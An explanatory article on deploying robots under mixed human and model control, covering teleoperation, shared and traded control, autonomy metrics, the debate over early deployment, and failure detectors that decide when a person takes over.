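# Deploying robots in stages under mixed human and model control

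## What is mixed-autonomy deployment of a robot?

The New York company Ultra builds robots that pack real customers' online orders in warehouses across the United States. A learned program moves the arms. When it has trouble, someone on a remote team intervenes so that the order still goes out correctly, and the data from the episode helps train the next version. Physical Intelligence (2026), which supplies the underlying model, published Ultra's account of this arrangement alongside a similar one from Weave, whose robots fold laundry in San Francisco while remote specialists correct the folds.

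Mixed-autonomy deployment means using a robot for real work while a program and one or more people share control of it. Developers usually intend the program to take over more of the control in stages. The practice has no settled name. In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023) call it human-in-the-loop deployment. They require that the human and robot together finish the task reliably from the start, and that the human's workload fall as the robot improves.

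"Mixed autonomy" also has an established meaning in traffic research. *Flow* (Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2017) uses it for roads shared by automated and human-driven cars, where the proportion of automated cars can range from zero to 100%. In robot deployment, the term instead refers to a mix of human and model control within a single robot's working day.

### The program that moves the robot

A policy is the program that turns what a robot senses into its next movements. Y Combinator's *Ultra* describes an early policy from the company Ultra that took in pictures from two cameras and put out positions for the arm's joints and gripper ten times a second. Ultra trained the policy on about two hours of teleoperation instead of writing rules for picking up an object. In teleoperation, a person moves the robot directly while a computer records the camera pictures and the person's commands.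 Training adjusts the policy until, given the same pictures, it produces commands close to the recorded ones. A teleoperator may stand beside the robot or sit in another city, and the controls vary. Ultra, for example, advertises for "robot pilots" who work in virtual reality.

Developers can train a policy for one job on two hours of recordings. For anything broader, they now tend to start from a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large model that takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs robot movements. The VLA serves as the base model, and training on a wide range of data has already given it some general ability to interpret images and instructions and to control a robot. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on data from one task, robot or site, to produce a policy for a particular job.

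*LocoPilot* (2026) gives a clear example. Its base model, MolmoAct2, has 5.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets). The model plans a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk, which the robot carries out before the model plans again. The researchers operated a robot remotely and fine-tuned the model on the recordings. They trained all of the part that produces movements, but only small components added to the part that handles images and language. The fine-tuned model could then follow instructions such as "Pick the red cube and place it on the blue base".

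In that set-up, the policy receives the camera streams, measurements of the robot's posture and the instruction. It issues the same kind of command as the teleoperator, through the same interface and at the same rate, so the software that carries out the commands doesn't have to change when one replaces the other. This makes switching between them in the middle of a task simple for the software, though not necessarily for the person. Whatever the person does while in control is already in the right form for training.

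### What the person does

The human role can take several forms, which differ in how much of the robot's movement the person determines.

Full teleoperation is at one end of the range, with a person controlling everything the robot does. The robot can do paid work this way before any policy exists for the job, and recordings of that work can be used to train one.

In shared control, a person and a model control the robot at the same time. Software combines their simultaneous commands according to a rule, which Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues call an arbitration law in *Shared Control/Autonomy*. A weighted average of the two commands is about the simplest such rule. More elaborate rules let the person adjust a movement while the model is still generating it. In *Assistron* (2026), for example, a vision-language-action (VLA) model makes the long reaching movements alone, and the system asks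 for the user's input when the robot comes into contact with objects, where such models tend to fail. That input steers the model's output without replacing it.

The commonest picture of mixed autonomy is probably the next one down: the policy works alone while a person watches, with the power to take over. Hagenow and colleagues list this alternation as traded control, to keep it apart from shared control. Liu and colleagues write it as a formula. Let *s* be the robot's present situation and *a* an action, and let *I*(*s*) equal 1 when the person is in control and 0 when the policy is. The behaviour of the team is then

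π(*a* | *s*) = *I*(*s*) · π_H(*a* | *s*) + (1 − *I*(*s*)) · π_R(*a* | *s*),

where π_H stands for the way the human acts and π_R for the robot's policy. Since *I* is always 0 or 1, exactly one of the two terms counts at any moment. Each passage of control from one to the other is a handover, and the behaviour recorded while the person intervenes is a correction. Here the person decides when to step in, an arrangement that roboticists call human-gated. If the robot's software makes that decision, the arrangement is robot-gated.

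Remote assistance leaves every movement to the machine. The distinction between remote assistance and remote driving comes from vehicle standards. SAE (2021), the vehicle engineers' association, explains it with a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle, which it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line into oncoming traffic. The car signals a person in the operations centre. It is remote driving if that person steers the car round the obstacle, and remote assistance if they only give information or advice, such as that the car may cross the line, and the car does the driving. BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines remote driving as performing the driving task in real time, and excludes any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance.

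Robot arms can work the same way. *Human Centered Pick And Place Automation*, a paper from the warehouse company Plus One Robotics, describes a remote worker, the "crew chief", who looks at the image from the robot's camera and clicks on the item to pick. The robot works out how to reach it.

How far assistance differs from control depends on whether the machine can reject bad advice. A machine that follows every suggestion is effectively under remote control, though the commands are coarser. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that its cars may use or reject advice from remote agents. Senator Markey's office reports that all seven driverless-car operators it questioned claimed their systems would ignore dangerous advice, but that a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on the claim.

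Spoken instruction is an even looser form of control, in which the person says what to do next and the policy supplies every movement. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, described the method in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. Levine's team began by teleoperating its robots. Once the model was good enough, the team found that it could improve the model further by standing next to the robot and telling it to pick up the cup and then put the cup in the sink. The method requires a fairly capable policy, because telling a robot to pick up a cup does not help if it does not know how to grasp one. Spoken instruction can overlap with remote assistance, since clicking on an item and saying "take the blue one" may give the robot the same information. The robot usually starts the exchange in remote assistance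 by signalling a difficulty, whereas the person starts it in spoken instruction by assigning a task.

When people review a robot's work afterward, they can affect only later tasks. They go through recordings of failures, near misses and stops, and may then retrain the policy, withdraw an update or bar the robot from handling certain items. Takeshi Ando suggests in *Deployment intelligence for physical AI* that for robots meant for lasting use, these recordings may be more valuable than recordings of success, because they show what keeps a robot from remaining useful.

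This order ranks control over movement, not effort. The operator in Liu and colleagues' system may use the controls only occasionally but has to watch continuously. Waymo's agents answer requests instead of watching continuously. Deployments also combine the forms. *Assistron* takes instructions in words, then requests shared control when the task becomes delicate. A warehouse robot could have a crew chief for routine problems, a teleoperator for serious ones and an engineer who reads the logs in the evening.

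### How a deployment widens

One way to move a deployment to its next stage is to reduce the human's control over one robot on one job. Another is to widen the operating domain, meaning the tasks, places and conditions in which the robot is allowed to work. Levine told Patel that the more narrowly a developer scopes the job, the earlier the robot can be deployed, and that the scope then grows as the robot becomes more competent, from making the coffee to running the coffee shop.

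A domain has limits besides physical boundaries. Ando includes workflow rules, network quality and the limits of the model's understanding. A hospital delivery robot can be inside its mapped area and still face conditions it can't handle, because the lifts are overloaded or the staff have changed their routine. A robot arm may be able to grasp an object but unable to tell that it is prohibited.

The remaining line is the number of robots per person. In *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction* (2006), Steinfeld, Fong and colleagues listed this as a standard measure called "fan out" and pointed out that it can be less than one, since the large military drones of the time each needed many people. The number rises mostly when people don't have to keep watching each robot. *Genie Centurion* (2025) uses a software module that predicts whether the task is being completed and calls for a human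 selectively, so one operator can oversee several robots. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

Expanding what a robot handles can make other measures of its autonomy look worse. When a developer lets a packing robot handle a new class of items, interventions will probably rise for a while, and each operator may be able to supervise fewer robots. A falling intervention rate is therefore weak evidence of improvement unless the operating domain has stayed the same, and a rising one may only mean that the robot is doing harder work.

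### Measuring the division of work

Five measures describe how a person and a model divide the work. Suppose a robot receives 400 orders in an eight-hour shift, and a person steps in once on each of 20 orders, for one minute each time.

| Measure | How to calculate it | In this shift |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy share | time with the policy in control ÷ working time | 460 ÷ 480 minutes = 95.8% |
| Interventions per hour | interventions ÷ working hours | 20 ÷ 8 = 2.5 |
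| Unaided success rate | orders packed correctly with no intervention ÷ all orders | at most 380 ÷ 400 = 95% |
| Success with help | orders packed correctly, with or without intervention ÷ all orders | possibly near 100% |
| Throughput | orders completed ÷ working hours | 400 ÷ 8 = 50 an hour |

The unaided rate is at most 95% because some of the 380 orders that nobody touched may contain the wrong item. Success with help is near 100% only if those 380 were right and the operator rescued all 20 of the others. A customer of the packing service sees success with help and throughput. Predicting how the station would perform without the operator requires the unaided rate, and even that is too optimistic if an unrescued failure would jam the station and delay the orders behind it.

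Autonomy share is the figure companies like to quote (Ultra reports 96.4% for one full shift), and it is easy to misread. If the operators get quicker, so that each intervention takes 15 seconds, the share rises to 99.0%, although the policy is no better and still fails on one order in twenty. If instead the policy works at half the speed, with 200 orders in the shift and the same 20 one-minute interventions, the share stays at 95.8% and the interventions at 2.5 an hour, but the unaided rate drops to 90% at best.

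The time a robot spends waiting for help is a further complication. Steinfeld and colleagues divide the response to a robot in difficulty into the time needed to deliver its request, for the operator to notice it, to understand the situation and plan, and to act. If the robot in the example stands idle for two minutes before each intervention, it loses 40 minutes of the shift. Its developer still reports 95.8% if those minutes count as autonomous, but 87.5% if they count against the policy.

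People also work while the robot runs autonomously, so subtracting the autonomy share from the total doesn't give the human's share. Liu and colleagues define workload as the expected value of *I*(*s*), the fraction of moments when the person is in control, which would be 4.2% in the example shift. This definition is convenient for training, but it leaves out time spent watching, even though a person who sat in front of the screen for eight hours did eight hours' work. Steinfeld and colleagues use the ratio of operator time to robot time, which can include work such as planning. If an operator spends five minutes planning a route that the robot then follows for an hour, the ratio is 1 to 12. Ando adds labour that robot logs don't record, such as an engineer repeatedly restarting the system or a manager negotiating access before each run, and wants developers to report intervention-free success,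 intervention rate and teleoperation time separately.

Published results often give only some of these figures. On the same web page, Physical Intelligence reports autonomy share and interventions per load for Weave's laundry robots, but success rate and throughput for Ultra's packing robots. Readers can't tell from these figures which robot relies more on human help.

Even on identical data, reasonable measures can disagree about which policy is better. Sergey Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, had four policies move spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another with the same arm, and recorded how long each successful placement took. Each policy's results form a curve showing the proportion of placements finished within a given time. An item lost beyond recovery counts as never placed, so the curve of a policy that loses items levels off below 100%. The usual measures all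 come from this curve. The success rate is its height at the tester's chosen time limit, and throughput depends on the average time of the placements that succeed within that limit. When two curves cross, because one policy is often quick and the other more dependable, the ranking depends on the measure. One of the four policies, ACT, came third on average speed relative to a person teleoperating the same arm, with failures counted as lost time, but first on the probability of beating that person on a single placement.

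Arkhangelskiy found that a longer time limit lowered measured throughput and lengthened the measured time between failures or requests for help. Slow recoveries that a short limit would have cut off now count as successes, and they lower the average speed. In a working warehouse, the limit is how long the operator waits before stepping in. With the same robot and policy, an operator who waits a minute will record fewer interventions and fewer orders per hour than one who waits ten seconds.

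## Why put a robot to work before it can work alone?

Levine's 2025 interview with Patel is the main statement of the case for putting robots to work before they are finished. Levine does not expect general-purpose robots to be completed in a laboratory and then deployed. Instead, a robot should start work once it has some basic competence, and use the experience it collects there to become good enough for more work. Levine calls this loop a flywheel, and told Patel that the date worth estimating is when it starts to turn, which could be very soon. Levine's median guess for a robot that can run a household alone was about five years.

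The plan depends on three claims: real work supplies data that developers can't get elsewhere, robots can fix most of their mistakes with objects, and human help makes an unreliable robot worth paying for. Any one of these could be false even if the other two are true.

### Data from real work

A policy becomes reliable by training on situations like those in which it fails, and many of these arise only in real work. Nobody wants to give real work to an unreliable robot, so a developer who waits for reliability may never get the data needed to achieve it. If a person steps in when the robot fails, the robot can do real work and collect that data before it is reliable. Heater (2026) pointed out in *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI* that carmakers have an easier time because cars already on the road can collect data.

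Useful data can also come from outside real work, so the claim that they come only from real work is false if taken literally. Physical Intelligence gathered much of its data by having people teleoperate robots in laboratories, mock homes and real homes. In autumn 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of household tasks that would be hard for robots, such as washing a frying pan and making a peanut butter sandwich. Levine told Heater that the company, which involved no customers in this work, managed almost all of them by collecting a little specialised data, without any new research. Holson admitted in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers.

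Paid data collection rarely produces unexpected failures, because people can't stage a failure they haven't thought of. So Levine looks for jobs that the robot already does decently but where it still fails occasionally and unpredictably. The idea comes from child psychology, where the "zone of proximal development" refers to tasks just beyond what a child can do.

A narrow job allows early release, but Levine told Heater that some repetitive tasks may have little value for the model after the first few hours. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) found evidence that variety matters. They trained one version of Physical Intelligence's general model, published in April 2026, without the fifth of their robot data that covered the widest range of tasks, and another without a randomly chosen fifth. The first version did much worse than the second on short tasks for which they had collected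 no data. A robot that folds the same box all day may therefore be the easiest to deploy but the least useful for improving a general model. A robot in a laundromat, where every load is different, is probably more useful for that purpose.

The most direct evidence comes from Weave's laundry robots. Physical Intelligence reports that including their data in the base model's training halved the interventions per load. The comparison was with a model trained without that data, so it doesn't show whether the same amount of laundry data collected in a lab would have worked as well.

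### Mistakes a robot can put right

Patel asked Levine why robots wouldn't repeat the history of self-driving cars, which took well over a decade to get from good demonstrations to ordinary service. Levine answered that perception software is far better than it was in 2009, and that mistakes in tasks like washing dishes do less harm than mistakes in driving. A teenager learning to drive needs an adult in the car, but most parents would let a child wash the dishes unsupervised, because a broken dish is a small loss. A robot can also correct some of its mistakes, whereas a car can't undo hitting someone. If a robot misfolds a shirt and then refolds it, the customer still gets a folded shirt and the developer gets a recording of the recovery.

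Patel observed that companies had deployed language models everywhere without any obvious flywheel, because the models weren't learning every job in the economy from their users. Levine replied that there is a slower loop, in which people study what the models do and then modify them, and that errors are easier to see in physical work. Anyone can see that a T-shirt is badly folded, but a person who receives a wrong answer may never find out.

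That is true of T-shirts, but less true of a case Levine described to Heater eight months later. A robot cleaning a kitchen washed a plate, dropped it on the floor, picked it up and put it away without rewashing it. The recovery was fine as a movement, but the plate was dirty again. Levine's other example was a robot that makes a good sandwich nine times out of ten and drops the tenth. Making another sandwich isn't enough, because somebody has to clean the floor. Levine considers handling such accidents about as hard as the whole problem of AI.

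Whether a mistake is reversible also depends on when someone notices it. A packer can swap a wrong item in seconds while the box is open, but not once the parcel is on a lorry. Some robot mistakes, like some driving mistakes, can't be undone at all, such as when a humanoid falls on a person. The argument is therefore a good reason to start with laundry and parcels, but it doesn't justify putting a heavy robot among small children.

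### The arithmetic of rescue

Levine also told Patel that "robot plus human is much better than just human or just robot". If he is right, customers have a reason to pay for the pair even if the robot's policy never improves. Whether he is right depends on how often the robot fails.

A task such as packing an order might take 50 steps, including grasping an item, opening a bag and putting the item inside. If the policy completes each step with probability *p*, and steps fail independently, the robot finishes the task unaided with probability *p*^50. If a person completes each failed step and then hands control back, the expected number of rescues per task is 50 × (1 − *p*).

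| Reliability per step | Tasks finished unaided | Rescues per task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 5 |
| 99% | 60.5% | 0.5 |
| 99.9% | 95.1% | 0.05 |
| 99.98% | 99.0% | 0.01 |

At 99% per step the robot would be useless on its own, since it would spoil two orders in five. With a helper it is a reasonable product that needs one rescue every two orders. At 90% it almost never finishes, and the helper hardly gains anything. Suppose that a teleoperator could do the whole task in five minutes and that each rescue takes one. Five rescues use up the entire five minutes, so the policy has saved no labour. At 99% the rescues take 30 seconds. (Neither figure includes time spent watching.)

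There is therefore a wide range of reliability in which a robot is worth deploying only with a person's help. To finish 99% of orders alone, a robot can fail at most about once in 5,000 steps. That failure rate is 50 times lower than that of a robot that needs help on every second order.

Real failures are not independent. This doesn't change the average number of rescues, which depends only on the average failure rate per step as long as each rescue leaves the robot in a normal situation, but it can greatly change the share of orders the robot finishes alone. Suppose the robot never fails on nine orders in ten, but fails at one step in ten on the tenth, which is full of shiny or floppy items. Its average reliability is still 99% per step, and it still needs 0.5 rescues per order. But it now finishes about 90% of orders alone instead of 60%, and it needs help about five times in each of the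 difficult orders. The developer can then remove most of the human work by excluding the awkward items. Staffing is harder, though, because a bad batch of items can make many robots need help at once.

Weave notes in Physical Intelligence's account that one slightly misplaced corner can spoil the final fold. A step that looks successful may therefore make every later step less likely to succeed, so reliability measured on isolated steps will overstate performance on the whole task.

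Recovery makes a policy more reliable. One that fails at one step in ten, but notices and repairs nine in ten of those failures itself, is in effect 99% reliable at each step. Reversible mistakes therefore cost less to handle, because the robot can fix some of them without human help.

### How good is the starting point?

The table also shows why a strong base model has to come first. A helper can carry a robot from 99% upward, but learning from scratch on the job won't get it to 99%. In an earlier interview with Imbue, Levine said that a robot left at home to practise washing dishes by trial and error would probably wave its arm and break the window, then the dishes, then itself. He told Patel that learning from experience takes far too long without prior knowledge, which training on demonstrations supplies.

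π0.7 is a fair measure of how much prior knowledge a robot can now bring to a job. It is a VLA with about five billion parameters. Its training data include failed attempts, runs by earlier models and human interventions, labelled for speed and quality so that the model can learn from a poor attempt without imitating it. Ai and colleagues then tested it with no further training for the particular task. On tasks that appeared in the training data, it often succeeded more than 90% of the time. On new tasks, or on familiar tasks with a robot that had never done them, it succeeded 60 to 80% of the time. If failures were independent, those last figures would correspond to between one rescue every two tasks and one every four or five.

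The most careful comparison used shirt folding. The researchers ran π0.7 on a pair of heavy industrial arms for which they had no laundry data, and it succeeded 80% of the time. Ten expert teleoperators, with an average of 375 hours of practice, succeeded 80.6% of the time on their first try at the same job with the same arms. The experts would presumably improve after a day on the new arms, but on a first morning at a customer's site, the model would do about as well as they would.

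Longer unfamiliar jobs still need a person. When researchers told π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it made some false starts and completed only part of the task, according to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026). It did much better with someone talking it through each step. The company searched the training data and found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some material from a public data set that it judged quite different from the test. The Decoder disagreed in *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, because the public footage shows a robot arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside, which is very nearly the same task. Ai and colleagues concede that with so much data they can't say for certain which tasks are new. This matters to a developer trying to predict the failure rate at the next site,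 because the 60 to 80% may apply only to jobs that closely resemble something in the data.

Since September 2026, general-purpose language models have become a second kind of starting point. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) connected OpenAI's GPT Astra to a Unitree G1 humanoid robot through a small library of ready-made skills for walking to a place, picking, placing and opening a drawer. The robot first explored an unfamiliar kitchen, and Astra built a digital copy of the room from what the robot recorded. Without any training for that kitchen, the robot then tidied away coffee bags and discarded spoiled cartons, and on another errand fetched medicine from a drawer that was out of view. The two errands show that the arrangement can work, but not how often it does.

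Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports success rates for models controlling a simulated G1 humanoid. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across ten tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43.

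Those 61 successes were concentrated in certain tasks, so the failures were not independent. Thirty came from three tasks at which Astra never failed: playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. All the models could also walk the robot to its goal every time. But in 90 attempts between them they got five dishes into the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. The robot could do some jobs nearly alone and should not yet attempt others, so a developer shouldn't treat it as one that needs help with four tasks in ten.

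Progress on real hardware is fast, but from a low base. The robotics company XDOF gave a two-armed robot 16 tasks, with 30 trials of each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months before. The new model also unfolded a T-shirt, which models had failed to do in all 143 earlier attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which combines many robot benchmarks, ranks language models first and second, ahead of every dedicated robot model. But on the hardest real-robot tasks in one of those benchmarks, the leader finishes only one in ten, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 in computing charges.

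GPT-6 Astra had to stop for seconds at a time to think about its next movement, and Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, quotes researchers who doubt that such a model can react to sudden changes or fit on board a robot. Tests by Anthropic suggest dividing the work between a language model and a pretrained controller. Language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but completed real tasks when they supervised such a controller. For paid work in late 2026, a fast vision-language-action (VLA) model or a library of tested skills still looks like the practical base, perhaps with a language model deciding what to do next.

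### The case for waiting

Rodney Brooks, a robotics pioneer, sets the most demanding standard for finishing a robot before deploying it. By his rule, a robot technology needs more than ten years of steady improvement after the laboratory demonstration before it is cheap, its limits are well known and it works 99.9% of the time. Each additional nine of reliability takes ten more years. To complete a 50-step task 99.9% of the time, a robot can fail only about one step in 50,000. Brooks also says that robots must not take away the agency of people who share their space, particularly when the robots are failing. Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way* reports his view that humanoids are not yet safe enough to be around humans. On this view, a developer should choose one narrow task, learn exactly where the machine fails, and release it when bystanders will never have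 to deal with a stuck robot.

Part of the reply is that the customer needs 99.9% reliability from the whole system, not from the policy alone. A robot and a remote operator together may come close to that from the first day. This works well at a packing bench but less well in a kitchen, where a robot waiting for help gets in people's way. Both sides also favour a narrow first task. They disagree about whether laboratory work can produce the last nines of reliability, and only evidence can settle that. Robots completed the tasks on Holson's list within months, but this doesn't refute the ten-year rule, because Brooks starts counting once a robot can do a task in a laboratory.

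Others accept early release but object to relying on a human supervisor, because people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works. The better it gets, the less ready they are for a serious failure, so partial autonomy could be most dangerous when it looks most successful. Google's self-driving project turned away from partial autonomy early on for this reason. The objection is strongest where a person has only seconds to react. It is much weaker when a robot arm can stop, hold still and ask for help, since the person no longer has to catch the failure in time. Errors that the robot doesn't notice, like the plate from the floor, remain a problem. Researchers can measure how well people supervise and how many failures robots detect for themselves.

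A more serious worry is that human help can hide slow progress. Brooks observes in *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* that most successful AI deployments have a human in the loop whose intelligence "smooths the edges", and that people who see a machine perform one task usually overestimate what else it can do. Customers see only how often the robot succeeds with help, so one that finishes 60% of orders alone can look like one that finishes 95% alone. If remote labour is cheap, the company may feel little pressure to improve the policy. Even when interventions fall, the company's own corrections may not be the reason, since Ultra's robots also got better with each new generation of Physical Intelligence's base model.

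This objection applies to staged deployment without measurement. Every human intervention leaves a record, and a company that publishes its robots' unaided success rate on a fixed set of tasks can't hide much about how well they work alone. Few companies publish that rate, so the worry is reasonable for now.

Rapid progress in 2026 has added a newer reason to hold back: a developer might do better to wait for improved base models than to deploy robots with human operators now. By Playground's measure, the leading system's odds of outscoring a fixed 2024 model doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September. If the faster pace held for another year, the best system would finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks, in about three minutes and for $12 each. Levine partly agrees with the case for waiting. He told Heater that developers who scale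 up too early may spend a long time on work that better technology would have made unnecessary. But the faster pace has lasted only three months, a short time from which to project a year. At the slower two-year pace, Playground expects the best system to finish only about a quarter of those tasks by late 2027, and a developer who had waited would have no customers and no recordings of what goes wrong at their sites.

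## How is it decided when a person takes over?

Human help works only if it arrives while the policy is failing, so every mixed deployment needs rules for when an intervention starts and ends. The operator decides both in a human-gated system. In a robot-gated system, software computes a score from what the robot senses and plans, and calls a person when the score crosses a threshold.

### Watching the robot or waiting for a call

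Human gating began as a fix for DAgger, an older training method that records an expert's actions in the situations the policy itself gets into. While collecting data, DAgger uses a weighted coin toss at every time step to choose whether the machine receives the expert's command or the policy's. When a person steers a car this way, the wheel responds only some of the time, which feels like lag and can change how they drive. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) instead lets the driver decide when to take over. On the test car, the driver took control by turning the wheel, kept it for as long as necessary and returned it by pressing a button. In simulation, the policy learned faster and more steadily than with DAgger, judged by how often it left the road or hit an obstacle.

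When a person decides when to take over, they can use information that the policy doesn't have, but someone has to watch the robot all the time. Kelly and colleagues warn against this method wherever a person can't quickly spot danger and react to it.

In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), software calls a person when the situation is either novel or risky. It uses both measures because a policy can fail in familiar situations. In the paper's main test, a simulated arm had to thread a ring over a cylinder. The ring getting wedged against the cylinder's side is a familiar situation, but the policy often can't free it. The supervisor sets a budget, such as calls on 1% of time steps, and the software sets the novelty and risk thresholds so that about 1% of past scores exceed each one.

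Ten volunteers then supervised three of these simulated robots at once. With human gating, they watched all three continuously, and the robots finished an average of 5.1 tasks per session. With ThriftyDAgger, they played a memory card game between calls for help, and the robots finished 9.2 tasks. But an older robot-gated method, SafeDAgger, called people about 22 times per session, compared with 8 for ThriftyDAgger, and the robots finished only 3.0 tasks. Robot gating therefore produced both the best and the worst results, depending on how well the software timed its calls.

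Some arrangements fall between leaving the decision entirely to the person and leaving it entirely to the robot. The method in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) uses people's decisions to intervene to learn when the robot should call for help, because a policy's uncertainty may not match what makes a person step in. *BlenDAgger* (2026) removes the gate and blends the person's corrections with the policy's commands, which is a form of shared control. Another option is to let both the person and the software switch control. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin tested this in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots* (2021), with robots driving through mock disaster sites. Letting both switch worked better than human-only switching in simulation, but on a real robot the operator and the switching software conflicted over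 control. A deployment that lets both switch probably needs a rule about whose decision takes priority.

### What a failure detector can measure

A failure detector turns some measurement into a score for how likely the policy is to fail. Researchers have tried five main kinds of measurement.

One signal that a person should take over is disagreement between models. Developers train several copies of a policy on different samples of the same demonstrations, and the copies tend to disagree more in situations that the demonstrations rarely covered. Running several copies of a model with billions of parameters takes a lot of computation, so with a vision-language-action model (VLA), researchers instead draw several plans from one model and measure how much they differ. This is still slower than drawing a single plan. *SAFE* (2025) reports that drawing ten plans instead of one made two of Physical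 Intelligence's models 1.5 and 2.2 times slower.

Unfamiliar images are easier to detect than failures because nobody has to collect examples of failure. A small network learns what the cameras see during successful runs and gives a high score to anything else. However, *EqC* (2026) points out that unfamiliarity is not the same as failure. A good policy may cope with a new tablecloth, in which case a takeover only disrupts it. It may also fail in a familiar scene, for example by dropping a cup that slipped.

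Predicted progress is closer to what the operator cares about. ThriftyDAgger's risk measure, for example, estimates the chance that the policy will reach its goal from the current situation. A vision-language model can also assess from the camera image whether the task is going well, but it is slow. *RoboBRIDGE* (2026) therefore runs a quick success check during the task and starts a full diagnosis only after a likely failure. *RAFAIL* (2026) uses such a model only in advance, to mark which relations between objects matter at each stage of successful demonstrations. A smaller detector then monitors those relations while the robot works.

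The policy's internal features are the numbers a VLA computes between receiving an image and outputting a movement. They can contain information about success that doesn't appear in the final command, and reading them takes almost no extra computation because the model has already produced them.

The remaining signal is inconsistency between successive action chunks. A policy usually plans more steps than it carries out before planning again, so consecutive chunks overlap. If the new chunk contradicts the old one over the shared steps, the policy may be switching between incompatible courses of action. STAC, the best-known version, compares 256 sampled chunks at every step. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured 1.45 seconds per step for STAC and about 0.04 for their own score, and left STAC out of their real-robot tests because it was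 too slow.

A robot can also fail with smooth, consistent movements. In the failures analysed in *Body and Soul* (2026), the robot chose the wrong target in 24% of cases and lost track of the task's order or progress in 19%. Novelty and consistency scores may both miss an arm that reaches steadily for the wrong bottle in a familiar scene. Catching that error requires a measurement that takes the instruction into account.

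### Detection results on real arms

*SAFE* detects failures from the internal features of VLAs. A very small network takes the features from the model's last layer at each step and adds up a failure score over the run. Its training runs were labelled only as successes or failures, so nobody had to mark when things went wrong. The detector adds less than a millisecond per step.

The test on a real Franka arm used 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or putting a lid on a pot, with 30 successes and 30 failures recorded on each. The detector was trained on ten tasks, and three were held out. The measure was ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random scores would give 50%. The best version reached 86.8% on new runs of the ten training tasks, but 64.2% on the three held-out tasks.

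So on an unfamiliar task the detector ranks more than a third of such pairs in the wrong order. The alternatives did worse on the same recordings. Two novelty detectors scored 46% and 52% on the held-out tasks, no better than chance, and a fast version of the chunk-consistency test scored 38%. The detector's approach did better in simulation, where it averaged 78% on held-out tasks. The researchers suspect this is because failures on the real arm were more varied and had less in common across tasks.

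Xu and colleagues designed FAIL-Detect for developers who have no recorded failures. The score that worked best uses a network trained to turn observations from successful runs into ordinary random noise. The score is the size of the network's output values, which are unusually large when an observation is unlike any from those runs.

The failure detector was tested on two real two-armed robot tasks, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successes it left alone, was about 74%, where guessing gives 50%. That figure uses the best-performing score in each setting, so a developer who has to choose one score in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy. The alarms often coincided with a visible event, such as an arm failing to complete a fold, which makes them easy for an operator to understand but also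 means that the mistake has sometimes already happened when the alarm goes off.

### A detector that also hands control back

Most detectors only raise an alarm and leave the operator to decide when to return control to the policy. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) automates both handovers, from policy to operator and back, on a robot with two arms and three cameras. The policy learned each task from 30 demonstrations, and the software compares the policy's planned actions with those in the demonstrations.

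1. Before deployment, the software stores every moment of the demonstrations as a pair: a numerical summary of the three camera views, and the next 40 movements.
2. While the policy is in control, the software takes the current views five times a second, together with the first 40 of the 100 movements that the policy has planned.
3. It finds up to 16 stored moments that look most like the present one. The worst-matching camera determines the similarity, so two good views can't hide a bad third.
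4. For each arm, it picks the three of those moments whose movements come closest to the plan, and it keeps the result for the arm that fits worse. This gives a visual-support score, for how alike the scenes are, and an action-risk score, for how far the plan departs from the demonstrations.
5. If support is too low or risk too high on two checks in a row, the operator gets control.
6. While the operator works, the policy goes on planning in the background without moving the arms. The software scores those plans 30 times a second and returns control after two acceptable ones in a row.

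Which stored moments the software searches depends on who is in control. While the policy runs, the software searches only short stretches of the best-matching demonstrations, because an object such as a half-folded towel can look much the same at two stages that call for different movements. These stretches can move forward but never back. If the robot keeps missing the same grasp, they eventually reach the end of the demonstrations, which counts as a reason to call the operator. In a test with a lowered object that the robot could not grasp, the software called the operator in all ten runs with this feature and in three of ten without it. Once the operator has control, the software searches all the stored moments, because the operator may have finished part of the task.

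The two handovers also have different thresholds. Tang and Zhi kept six demonstrations out of training and scored them as if the policy were running. A plan counts against the policy if its support falls in the lowest 5% of those scores or its risk in the highest 5%. To regain control, the policy needs a plan outside the worst 30% on both measures. This gap keeps control from switching back and forth repeatedly. Hoque and colleagues likewise made it harder for the robot to regain control than to keep it.

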